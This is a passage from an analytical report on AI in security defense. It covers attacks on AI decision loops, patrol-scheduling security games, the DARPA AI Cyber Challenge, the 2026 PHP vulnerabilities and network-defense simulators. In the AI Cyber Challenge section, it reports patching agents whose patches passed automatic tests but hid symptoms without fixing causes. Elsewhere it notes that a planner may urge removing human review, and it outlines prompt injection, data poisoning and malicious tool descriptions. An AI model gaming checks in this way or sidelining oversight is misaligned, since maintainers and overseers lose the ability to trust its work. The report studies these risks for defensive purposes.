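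Shah's safeguard, like the strategic choices that Drexler leaves to people, is weakest under time pressure, so the loop loses its inspection point in the same cases that led people to automate it. The planner may itself recommend removing that point. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan within its owner's resources will count itself among those resources, and may propose that the owner let it act.

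Schneier and Raghavan raise a danger that exists whether or not the loop has goals of its own. They use the "OODA loop", a model of combat decisions by the American colonel John Boyd, in which a pilot must observe, orient, decide and act faster than the enemy. An attacker can corrupt an AI system at each of these stages:

- **Observe:** a sticker can fool a camera, and a line of text can fool a language model.
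- **Orient:** an attacker can poison training data months before anyone deploys the model.
- **Decide:** tampering with later training can teach the model to trust malicious sources.
- **Act:** a tool can have a misleading description, so that a command to query a database in fact copies it to the attacker.

Speed doesn't protect a system when an attacker controls what the system sees, and it leaves less time for checks. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that designers can have only two of fast, smart and secure.

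Schneier and Raghavan support this claim with argument rather than measurements, and their argument concerns language models that take in instructions and outside data as one stream of text. Defensive systems face the same problem because they must examine an intruder's e-mails and files. However, the deliberately limited models that Schneier and Raghavan say result from choosing speed and security closely resemble bounded services. Dividing the loop helps if little can pass between its parts. A detector that can only answer "normal", "suspicious" or "unknown" may be wrong, but it cannot relay an attacker's instructions to the planner, as a detector that writes a paragraph could.

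An operating envelope limits the damage even when the whole loop fails. Suppose the executor can disconnect at most 20 computers, for an hour each, and no part of the loop can change those numbers. An attacker who controlled every stage could use the executor to disconnect only 20 computers for an hour. But if a real attack reached 2,000 computers, that limit would be far too low, and somebody would have to decide quickly whether to raise it.

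## Security games and the patrol schedules built on them

Since 2007, police and other security agencies have planned some patrols with software that works out how an attacker would respond to them. The software solves a problem in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, then produces a schedule and stops. It models an intelligent opponent but has no goal beyond finding the best answer to one calculation. It also has a record of use in the field, which the arguments about services and agents lack.

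### How the game works

A defender with too few patrols to guard every target has to leave some open, and anyone who watches a fixed routine can learn which ones. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender instead commits to a random schedule that gives each target some probability of being guarded. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities but cannot know where the patrol will be on a particular day. The attacker then chooses the target with the highest expected payoff. This choice is called the best response.

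Suppose one patrol has to protect two targets, A and B. An attacker gains 8 at A or 4 at B if the patrol is elsewhere, and loses 2 if caught at either. The game is zero-sum, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Chance of guarding A | Chance of guarding B | Attacker's average gain at A | Attacker's average gain at B | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −2 | 4 | B, for 4 |
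| 50% | 50% | 3 | 1 | A, for 3 |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 | Either, for 1.75 |

If the patrol always guards A, the attacker will choose B, and if it splits its time evenly, the attacker will choose A. The defender does best when both targets are equally attractive to the attacker, because guarding either one more would make the other a better target. If *a* is the chance of guarding A, the attacker expects a payoff of 8 − 10*a* at A and 6*a* − 2 at B. These are equal when *a* is 10/16, or 62.5%. The software then picks each day's post at random with those odds, so the patrol guards A on about five days in eight.

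The general game has many targets, and each target *t* has a coverage probability *c*(*t*). The attacker's expected payoff from attacking *t* is

*c*(*t*) × (payoff if caught) + (1 − *c*(*t*)) × (payoff if not caught).

The defender's payoff is calculated the same way, with different numbers. The solver looks for the probabilities that give the defender the highest payoff at whichever target the attacker would then choose, using only the patrols available. One method takes each target in turn, finds the best probabilities for the defender among those that would make the attacker choose that target, and keeps the best result overall.

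Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, made large security games solvable by using the fact that payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target has a guard. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten patrols to 100 targets, but the solver needs only 100 probabilities, one for each target. It took less than 15 minutes on a game with thousands of flights and hundreds of air marshals.

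### What commitment is worth

In a zero-sum game, the defender's best probabilities are the same whether or not the attacker can see them. Real games may not be zero-sum. For example, a terrorist who is caught may still value the publicity. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) uses a small abstract game to show how a leader can then gain by committing first. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

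| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both players choose at once, the leader always does better by playing a, so the follower plays c and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to choosing between a and b by tossing a coin, the follower plays d, which averages 1 for the follower against 0.5 for c, and the leader averages 4.5.

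If the leader plays action a two-thirds of the time, the follower is indifferent between c and d. The leader gets 4.67 if the follower chooses d, but only 2.67 if the follower chooses c. The usual solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, since the leader can induce that choice by changing the probabilities slightly. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) treats the problem as general, dividing strong commitments into those that involve no randomizing and those that are unstable.

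The assumption made little difference for one deployed system, the dog patrols at Los Angeles airport. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) recalculated the patrols' results for attackers who broke ties at random or in the way worst for the police, and the police did about as well.

### Airport police and air marshals

Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) in August 2007. It chose when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and run bomb-sniffing dog patrols in its eight terminals. USC Viterbi, the engineering school whose researchers built ARMOR, described its screen as having a blank schedule and a button labeled "randomize".

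ARMOR ran on a computer with no network connection and had no authority over anyone. Officers could require or forbid a checkpoint at a given time, and the program alerted them if their changes forced a choice it would otherwise have been unlikely to make. But in practice they left the schedules alone. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that the schedules were good, though officers who had stopped checking them would also have left them unchanged.

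The model allowed for several types of attacker. If the police thought there was a 20% chance of facing a well-financed terrorist and an 80% chance of facing an amateur, the solver would weight the payoffs accordingly. The solver's schedules replaced a rotation with small random changes that never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running. An attacker who knew that rule could eliminate one road every day. In simulations, an attacker who recorded checkpoints for up to 100 days and looked for patterns did more damage against the old methods than against ARMOR.

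Other simulations suggested that three dog teams scheduled by the solver would protect the airport better than six sent to terminals at random. The police's average payoff was 1.11 with three teams and −1.47 with six. But these simulations used the same payoffs and perfectly rational attacker as the solver, which favored its schedule.

The field data are harder to interpret. Checkpoints detected 30 drug-related offenses in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR arrived. Jain and colleagues warned against concluding much from this, because the number of checkpoints had varied. According to Taylor and colleagues, the police had run one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day, but later had the budget for several, which they moved around. More checkpoints would probably have found more drugs under almost any schedule. The game also did not model drug couriers as its attackers.

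The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on American flights, began limited use of a similar program called IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling) in October 2009. Its scheduling problem was much larger, because airlines fly tens of thousands of flights a day and each marshal needs a tour that ends in the home city. Officials also have to give IRIS four payoffs for each flight, for the attacker and the defender with and without a marshal aboard. In a test with 2,571 flights, that would have meant entering 10,284 values. The developers let officials rate general attributes of flights instead, which took 114 values.

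The service evaluated IRIS internally and approved a pilot program, but disclosed no details. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that the service still used IRIS in 2020 and that the airport police kept ARMOR for ten years. Long use suggests that officials found the schedules practical, but it is weak evidence that the schedules would have stopped an attack.

### Attackers who make mistakes

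ARMOR and IRIS assumed an attacker who always finds the best target. People often choose worse ones, and a model called quantal response allows for this by making better choices more likely without making them certain. If the attacker's expected payoff at target *i* is *G*(*i*), the probability of an attack there is

*q*(*i*) = e^(λ*G*(*i*)) / Σ e^(λ*G*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all targets *j*, and λ measures how reliably the attacker chooses well. In the two-target example with an even split, A is worth 3 to the attacker and B is worth 1. An attacker with λ at 0 picks at random. With λ at 0.5 the chance of an attack on A is 73%, and with λ at 1.5 it is 95%.

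The model changes the best schedule. Against a very erratic attacker, with λ at 0.1, the defender should guard A about 78% of the time, which lowers the expected loss from 1.75 to about 1.59. But if the attacker is a perfect planner, B is worth 2.7 to the attacker under that schedule. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) treats quantal response as a safeguard against a wrong model of the attacker, in games where the defender uses deception, but the protection depends on choosing λ well.

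In *Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System*, An et al. (2013) describe what they believe was the first use of the quantal response model in the field. Their system, PROTECT, has scheduled Coast Guard boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 4 was nearly perfectly rational, and one with a λ of 0.5 acted nearly at random. Nobody had measured λ for terrorists, and Coast Guard experts on terrorist behavior advised allowing for a broad range. The developers chose 1.5, a sensible hedge that worked best on average if the true value lay anywhere between 0.5 and 4.

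The evidence that quantal response improves schedules came from an online game. Participants played attackers choosing among eight targets, three of which had guards, and earned about $14 on average. The experiment covered seven sets of payoffs, with 40 attackers for each. Schedules based on quantal response did better than those that assumed a perfect attacker in all seven, and significantly better in five. Paid volunteers may not choose as terrorists do, but the results are evidence against the assumption that people always find the best target.

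In Boston, PROTECT removed a visible pattern from the Coast Guard's patrols. Before that, patrols were frequent on one day of the week and scarce on another, and the more valuable targets did not consistently get more visits. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began reporting some illicit activity in the port, which had no earlier documented reports of it, although the Coast Guard had added no boats. However, the mock attackers had also taught the crews how to patrol better, so the improvement cannot be credited to the schedule alone.

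Some users doubted that the schedules were random. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. With 60 random starting times, chance would leave about two of the 24 hours unused, as happened in the test.

### Testing when attacks are rare

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a survey, describes testing these systems in the field as a long-standing major open challenge. Serious attacks are rare, so a port or airport can go years without one whether its patrol schedule is good or bad. Taylor and colleagues note that measuring deterrence would require knowing how many attacks the security prevented. Switching a defense off on some days to compare results might be unethical, and staging surprise attacks could get someone shot.

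Fare evasion has none of these problems, because it is common and fairly harmless. Researchers' first patrol schedules for the Los Angeles subway failed in practice because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then could not follow the rest of the plan. The second version allowed for interruptions by modeling a patrol as a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Perrault and colleagues report that in a 21-day comparison in 2013, patrols using this version caught significantly more evaders than the usual patrols.

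This is much better evidence than the drug finds at the airport because it compared two methods directly. But it tested only part of the theory. Catching more evaders is different from reducing evasion, and a fare evader has little reason to study patrols for weeks beforehand. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges legitimate concerns about whether a model in which the attacker observes the defender first suits every case.

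### Poachers and schedules that learn

Poaching provides far more data than terrorism. At Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, rangers remove more than a thousand snares a year. PAWS (the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) learns from records of these finds. It divides a park into squares one kilometer wide and predicts the risk in each from features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. A separate program then searches for the patrols likely to find the most snares, given that rangers must start and finish at their post and can walk only a limited distance. A third program adjusts the plan to the terrain.

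An early version of the poaching model extended the kind of behavioral model developed for public security, with only partial success. Few grid squares had any recorded poaching, and rangers sometimes missed snares, so an empty record could mean either that a square had no snares or that nobody had searched it properly. Later versions trained separate predictors for different levels of patrol effort and combined them.

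The field tests are the strongest in this line of work. In the first, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park went to two rarely patrolled areas that the model rated as hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of past months. In a larger test, rangers visited 27 areas and found ten times as many snares per kilometer in those the model rated high-risk as in those rated low-risk. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes further tests in Uganda and Cambodia. The researchers did not tell the rangers how the model had rated each area, so the rangers could not search harder where they expected to find more.

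These tests show that the model could predict where poachers had set snares, but not that PAWS reduced poaching. The number of snares found is also an imperfect target for the planner, since a patrol that scared poachers away would find fewer.

PAWS leaves the final choice of route to the rangers. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next Netflix of ranger AI serves up poaching predictions* (2020) describes how two of the researchers rode with rangers in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary and saw them leave their planned path to follow clues such as trampled grass. The researchers concluded that prescribing an exact route was unrealistic. After learning that patrols camped overnight, they also added campsites with running water to the recommendations.

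A solver can even plan deception without wanting to deceive. Conservation drones can flash a light to warn poachers that they have been seen, but poachers will ignore the light if rangers seldom follow. Suppose a ranger is nearby in 30% of encounters, and a poacher flees if the warning is at least 50% likely to be genuine. The drone can flash whenever a ranger is near and bluff in 43% of the other encounters. Half of its warnings are then genuine, so poachers flee whenever it flashes, which is in 60% of encounters. Perrault and colleagues describe a solver that finds the best bluffing rate for more complicated cases, although they report only simulations, in which the drones never miss a poacher.

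Poachers can also learn, and move when rangers start patrolling their usual places. PAWS can respond when its developers retrain it on new records. Some theoretical work instead studies a defender that updates its schedule continually as attacks come in. Researchers usually judge such a method by its regret, the difference between its total payoff and that of the best fixed schedule chosen with hindsight.

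*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Personnat and colleagues that, in a related game with several attackers, regret (the defender's total shortfall) over *T* rounds grows at least in proportion to √*T*. The average shortfall per round can shrink no faster than 1/√*T*, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. A park with a thousand snares a year might provide enough rounds, but bombings at an airport are too rare for a defender to learn from them this way.

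A defender that learns this way no longer has the limit on memory, because each schedule depends on the results of earlier ones. It may also send patrols somewhere partly to find out what happens, which makes it closer to an agent than ARMOR was. People still give it its targets and define the payoff it tries to improve.

### When the attacker leaves the game

People chose the targets and payoffs in ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT, including the attackers' payoffs, which they had to estimate. At the Los Angeles airport, experts supplied formulas based on factors such as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would gain. The police could raise a target's value if intelligence suggested a threat. The air marshals provided their own values and kept them secret, while the Coast Guard hired a risk analysis company.

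Mistakes in these numbers lead to bad schedules. Suppose an attacker in the two-target example actually gains 8 at B, though the experts estimated 4. The schedule that guards B 37.5% of the time gives the attacker 4.25, while an even split would allow only 3. Taylor and colleagues warned that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. But when they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, ARMOR's schedules hardly changed. This was a mild test because it didn't change the attacker's preferences, which largely determine which target is tempting.

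An attacker may also have an option that nobody entered in the model. Suppose there is a third target, C, worth 5 to an attacker who isn't caught. If C is missing from the list, the solver gives it no protection and the attacker gains 5 instead of the calculated 1.75. With C on the list, the best schedule for the same single patrol would limit the attacker's gain to about 2.9.

Every deployed system leaves out some threats. Tambe, who led ARMOR's development, told Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the airport police were most worried about a vehicle bomb when they adopted the system. PROTECT's developers deferred work on coordinated attacks and on attackers who watch the patrols in real time. The usual models also assume a fixed attack capacity and a single target. The 2026 paper on online learning argues that this "rarely holds in practice" and allows the number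 of targets under attack to vary.

Attackers can also go elsewhere. If ARMOR's patrols led a terrorist to attack another city instead, Taylor and colleagues would count that as a success, because ARMOR was meant to defend the airport. A national government might disagree, but to plan for both cities it would need a game that included them, with payoffs that both police forces accepted.

The systems are easy to correct. ARMOR's users could add a new type of attacker or change a target's value and run the solver again. But somebody first has to learn that C exists, and the patrol records are unlikely to show it because the schedule never sends anyone there.

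## Competitions in automated bug finding and patching

Software defenses are easier to test than airport patrols, because software flaws are common and attacks on airports are rare. Researchers can also plant flaws on purpose and count how many a defense finds. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two large competitions that test defenses this way. The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and repair flaws in other software without human help. Repairing flaws doesn't require a model of the attacker, because no intruder can use a flaw once it is gone.

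### How a cyber reasoning system works

Suppose a program opens image files. Each file states the picture's size, and the program sets aside that much memory. If a file states a small size but contains a larger picture, and the program doesn't check for this, it will write past the end of that memory. An attacker may be able to use this bug to take control of the computer. A cyber reasoning system would handle the bug in five steps.

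1. It finds a suspicious place in the code. The traditional tool is a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new code. The inputs go through a harness, a small program that passes them to the part under test. A language model can also read the code and pick out likely mistakes.
2. It proves the flaw by producing an input, in this case a malformed image, that reliably makes the program fail. Extra checks in the test copy stop the program when it touches memory it shouldn't.
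3. It writes a patch, usually by having a language model trace the failure to its cause and change the code there.
4. It tests the patch by rebuilding the program, trying the malformed image again and running the project's own tests. If anything fails, it goes back to step 3 with the error messages.
5. It discards duplicates and submits the proof and the patch.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code and results of all seven finalists in the second competition and found that every one used some version of this loop. The steps suit bounded services because each produces something that the next can check. Team Atlanta, which won, calls such checks "oracles" and says that running many methods side by side only works when an oracle can identify the right answers. Other security work rarely has such good checks. An unfamiliar login, for example, doesn't cause a crash and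 may come from an intruder or an employee on vacation.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA's first competition of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ended in August 2016 with a final between seven machines. Each machine defended its own copies of a set of programs while attacking its rivals' copies, so it had to write both patches and working attacks. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won. It then played against teams of people in the hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference, and finished last.

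The machines had live opponents, but in an artificial setting. The organizers wrote the programs for the event, and these ran on a special operating system. According to Team Atlanta, it offered only seven system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). Ordinary systems offer hundreds. When the team later tried existing analysis tools on real software, even the best needed substantial engineering before they worked.

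### The 2025 final

The second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source programs written in C and Java. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. The 2025 final lasted about 143 hours, during which nobody could touch the systems. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

The organizers set 53 challenge projects, based on software such as curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole program in some projects and six hours to examine a recent change in others. The organizers made most of the planted flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that language models could not rely on memorized answers.

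A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. A system could earn 1 more for judging whether an outside bug report was genuine, and up to 7 for correctly linking the findings that concerned one flaw, though a wrong link lost points. Proofs, patches and judgments lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied each project's score by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

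where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

Carney reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the seven systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. In the semifinal they found 22 of 59 and patched 15. The average time to patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes, and each successful result cost about $152.

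### Why the counts differ

The ceremony's figures work out to 77% of the planted flaws found and 61% patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives 86% and 68%, because the competition's administrator recounted the planted flaws and got 63 instead of 70. The numbers found (54) and patched (43) did not change. The correction does not include a reason for the lower count. Five of the 53 projects had no harness and did not count toward the score, which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues leave those projects out and also count 63 flaws, in 48 projects. One sentence on DARPA's page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but that share would be 80% (43 of 54).

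The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues list 25 flaws and 12 patches. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its figures when it announced the winners, and the academic analysis came out six months later. The total also depends on how crashes are grouped into flaws. Nine of the 25 are in one program, PDFBox, and several of those are the same kind of crash.

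DARPA's 45-minute figure probably does not cover the whole job of finding and patching a flaw. In the academic analysis, the average patch arrived 24% of the way through a project's time limit, nearly an hour and a half into a six-hour project or almost three hours into a 12-hour one. DARPA may have started timing only when a system found the flaw.

The figure of $152 per success needs even more care. Carney counts a proof, a patch, a judgment on a bug report or a set of linked findings as a success. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, which implies about 2,360 successes at $152 each. The accuracy figures in the academic analysis imply only about 430 correct results once duplicates are removed, or roughly $830 each. Duplicate proofs could explain most of the difference, since one system, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it crashed. The winning team spent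 $103,300 and its system produced 31 correct patches, or about $3,300 per patch.

### Set workflows and free-running agents

The three prizewinning teams divided the work differently, so the competition's final is a rough test of Ngo's doubt that complex tasks split neatly into services.

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, built Buttercup, which came second. Its designers used their own expertise to break each project into defined subtasks, and used language models only where traditional tools fell short. They avoided the most powerful models because they believed cheaper ones would be good enough if the problem was well divided. Trail of Bits (2025) says that Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19.

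RoboDuck, built by the security company Theori, came third and was the most agentic of the seven. It kept a list of possible flaws and let language-model agents decide how to investigate each one. It also submitted some patches for flaws it had not managed to trigger.

Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, was a collection of independent systems. Three looked for flaws by different methods, and eight patching agents used different approaches to repairs. They shared as little as possible, so that a failure in one would not stop the others.

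| System | Design | Final score | Patches counted | Correct patches | Total spending | Last active phase, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Independent systems in parallel | 392.8 | 37 | 31 (83.8%) | $103,300 | 7 |
| Buttercup | Set workflows | 219.4 | 24 | 19 (79.2%) | $39,600 | 3 |
| RoboDuck | Free-running agents | 210.7 | 63 | 20 (31.7%) | $31,800 | 4 |

Buttercup, which used a set workflow, finished ahead of RoboDuck, which used free-running agents, because it submitted fewer wrong patches. The two systems produced almost the same number of correct patches, but Buttercup submitted five wrong ones and RoboDuck submitted 43. RoboDuck led by 227 points to 220 before the penalty for inaccuracy. The penalty lowered its score by 16.3 points and dropped it out of second place, which was worth an extra $1.5 million in prize money.

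A software maintainer who had to read all 63 of RoboDuck's patches would have good reason to prefer Buttercup. But RoboDuck's 31.7% accuracy also depends on how the organizers treated duplicates. When several patches fixed the same flaws, they credited the smallest set that covered them all and marked the others inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues traced RoboDuck's errors mainly to bursts of submissions on one or two projects, probably because it wrote patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. Better deduplication might have fixed that without making the system less agentic.

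Two other systems show that patch accuracy was only loosely related to design. Artiphishell, which coordinated 53 components, had 100% patch accuracy, but with only 11 successful patches. FuzzingBrain ran 23 simple strategies, each in its own script, and 23.3% of its patches were correct.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Buttercup and RoboDuck both stopped partway. The organizers released projects in seven phases, and their records show no activity from Buttercup after the third or from RoboDuck after the fourth. The final scores therefore depend heavily on how long each system ran. The Java scores are fairer to compare because the organizers released all but one of the planted Java flaws in the first two phases, when both systems were working. RoboDuck scored 106.3 on Java and Buttercup scored 63.8.

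That result is only weak evidence for the agentic design. The teams differed in skill, chose different language models and spent different amounts. Each team built only one kind of system, so nobody can separate the effect of the design from the effect of the team. All three systems also mixed the approaches. Buttercup used agents inside its workflows, and RoboDuck's agents worked within a fixed sequence of finding, proving and patching.

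### What reliability was worth

Atlantis led at the end of the second phase, but it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. Zhang and colleagues tested how much simple methods could have achieved. An ordinary fuzzer, given 16 processors for each harness and up to six hours, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two basic patching agents, given a correct proof for each flaw, together repaired 36. They estimate that a system that applied these methods reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

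The estimate comes partly from interested parties, since a member of Team Atlanta and people from other finalists and the organizers co-wrote the paper. All the finalists had a chance to review the paper's statements about them. The basic methods also ran under ideal conditions, where they didn't have to choose among dozens of projects or recover from a failed build.

The finalists found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, and the paper attributes this mainly to the language models. Random changes to a file rarely produce a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form, but a model that has read the code can write a script that makes one.

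Many of the failures were mundane. One flaw caused a crash only on the second attempt, so systems that tried each input once discarded a valid proof. Wireshark's test programs were so large that they filled the disks of some systems. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta discovered that Atlantis skipped patching for any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to exclude test code. In the team's last test, the project names contained "ossfuzz", so the rule would have blocked every patch. The team later found that no project in the final had such a name.

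These failures are relevant to the limits on duration and authority. During six days without supervision, small bugs led to lost phases, and someone allowed to restart Buttercup or RoboDuck might have saved many points. The contest banned human help, but a company using such a system could easily have an engineer supervise it, because its software does not have to be patched within seconds.

### Patches that pass every test

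The same laboratory comparison revealed a weakness in step 4. Claude Code, a general programming assistant, produced patches that passed all the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent built for security repairs, passed the checks on 57 flaws, but reviewers rejected its patches for 26 of those.

Some patches hid a bug's symptom without fixing the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit the number of repetitions and leave the faulty logic in place. Another patch stopped a program from releasing the same memory twice by deleting one of the releases, so the memory was sometimes never released. A third changed where links inside an archive pointed instead of only rejecting the dangerous ones.

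A proof shows that a patch blocks one bad input, but not that it blocks every similar input or that the program still does everything its users need. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a better model will not eliminate them completely, because the tests can still pass an incorrect patch. This is a strong reason to have a person approve each patch, at least for important software.

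### What the contest never asked for

The 2025 systems ran on isolated networks, and no rival could attack their patches or change its methods in response. In that respect the contest was easier than its 2016 predecessor, though its software was much harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could let systems attack each other's patches.

The organizers also chose the programs and supplied the harnesses, which specified where each system should feed its inputs. In practical security work, much of the judgment goes into deciding which of thousands of programs to examine and which parts of them an attacker could reach. Submissions went to a scoring server, and no system deployed a fix to software in use.

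Even RoboDuck was tightly bounded. Its agents chose their own steps, but people set the task, the deadline and the budget, and the system had authority only to submit answers. The final is good evidence that finding and repairing flaws does not require an open-ended goal, but it provides almost no evidence about defending a live network, where the defender has to respond to an intruder who is already inside.

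### From contest to audits of real software

By 2026, AI systems were doing similar work on software that people depended on. In June, OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, a program that pays for security audits of open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports more than 30 participating projects, including curl, Python and Go. The company had concluded that its models found flaws faster than people could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026).

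In this program, people handle the steps that the competition left out. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that each audit begins with a consultation with the project's maintainers. Security engineers review the findings before passing them on, then help to write and test the patches. This spares volunteers a flood of dubious reports, but the number of engineers limits how quickly the work can go.

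The most serious case so far involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In August 2026 the security company Calif found a critical flaw during an audit under the program, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the problem independently some weeks later with models from Google and OpenAI. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two flaws eventually patched let an attacker without a password run code on almost any server that used PHP.

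*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had already found one of the flaws in 2024 but could not agree on a fix. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) adds that researchers at the time did not think the bugs were exploitable. AI made the difference at step 2, proving the flaw, because a working attack turned a known problem into an emergency.

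OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do, but Calif said that it had used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. If Calif is right, the researchers chose the target, as the competition's organizers had done for the finalists. Calif's account is also less reassuring about attackers, who can buy the same models and read the same history.

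### The race to install the fix

A published patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. In July 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, about 90 minutes after its emergency patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Because AI can now quickly turn news of a flaw into a working attack, the companies that knew about the PHP flaws planned to keep them secret until patches were ready. They almost succeeded, according to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026).

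News of critical PHP vulnerabilities leaked one day before the planned patch release (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The cybersecurity agencies of Britain and the European Union advised organizations to take systems offline, and many websites went offline before a patch was available. When the patches came out on October 21, operators had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

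Attackers may have started before the patches were released. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, four days earlier, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the release. Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open-source software, shipped fixes before the agreed date and argued that reports of attacks justified doing so. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports did not hold up. Early fixes protect the customers who get them but give attackers a clue they can use against everyone else.

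The damage was much smaller than many had feared. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries, but Whittaker concluded in late October that defenders had largely prevented mass hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. The limited damage could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was smaller than it looked.

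In the PHP case, people did the slow steps. About two months passed between Calif's discovery and the patches, and then every operator had to install them. Amdahl's law applies here too. If finding a flaw takes a day, repairing it takes 45 minutes and installing the repair takes a week, doubling the speed of the repair shortens the whole process by about 0.2%.

This creates pressure to give machines standing authority to install fixes. That authority can be narrow. An updater might install only releases signed by a program's maintainers, on one server, and restore the old version if the website stops working. It needs no model of the attacker and no goal beyond keeping the program up to date. But a faulty patch, or one from an intruder who has stolen the maintainers' signing key, would reach every server that runs such an updater as fast as a good one. An operator can reduce that risk by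 updating a few servers first, but the others remain open to attack while the operator watches for problems.

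## Laboratory tests of AI network defenders

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside the network, so the defender has to keep choosing responses as the attack develops. Each response can disrupt work. Wiping and reinstalling a healthy computer, for example, interrupts the person using it. Developers train and test AI systems for this job in simulators, because a system trained on a company's live network would make its early mistakes during real intrusions.

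Laboratories also test whether capable general models keep to their assigned tasks. This matters for defense because developers now build security tools on the same models that write essays and software. A defender made for a simulator can choose only from the simulator's list of moves, whereas a general model with an internet connection has no such list.

### How the CAGE challenges work

The most widely used simulated tests are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions that began in 2021. They run on CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator in which red agents attack a computer network, blue agents defend it and green agents imitate ordinary users.

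*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) describes the network in the second challenge as having only 12 machines, in three sections divided by firewalls. The fourth challenge is larger, with several blue agents each guarding a different part of the network. The simulator changes the number of servers and user computers every episode, so a defender can't memorize the layout.

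A defender has to infer where the intruder is from alerts, some of them misleading. It can respond by examining a computer, setting up a decoy, removing a malicious process, restoring a computer from a clean copy or blocking traffic. In the fourth challenge, an episode lasts 500 steps. The team's score starts at zero and can only fall, so −130 is better than −190. The team loses points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action.

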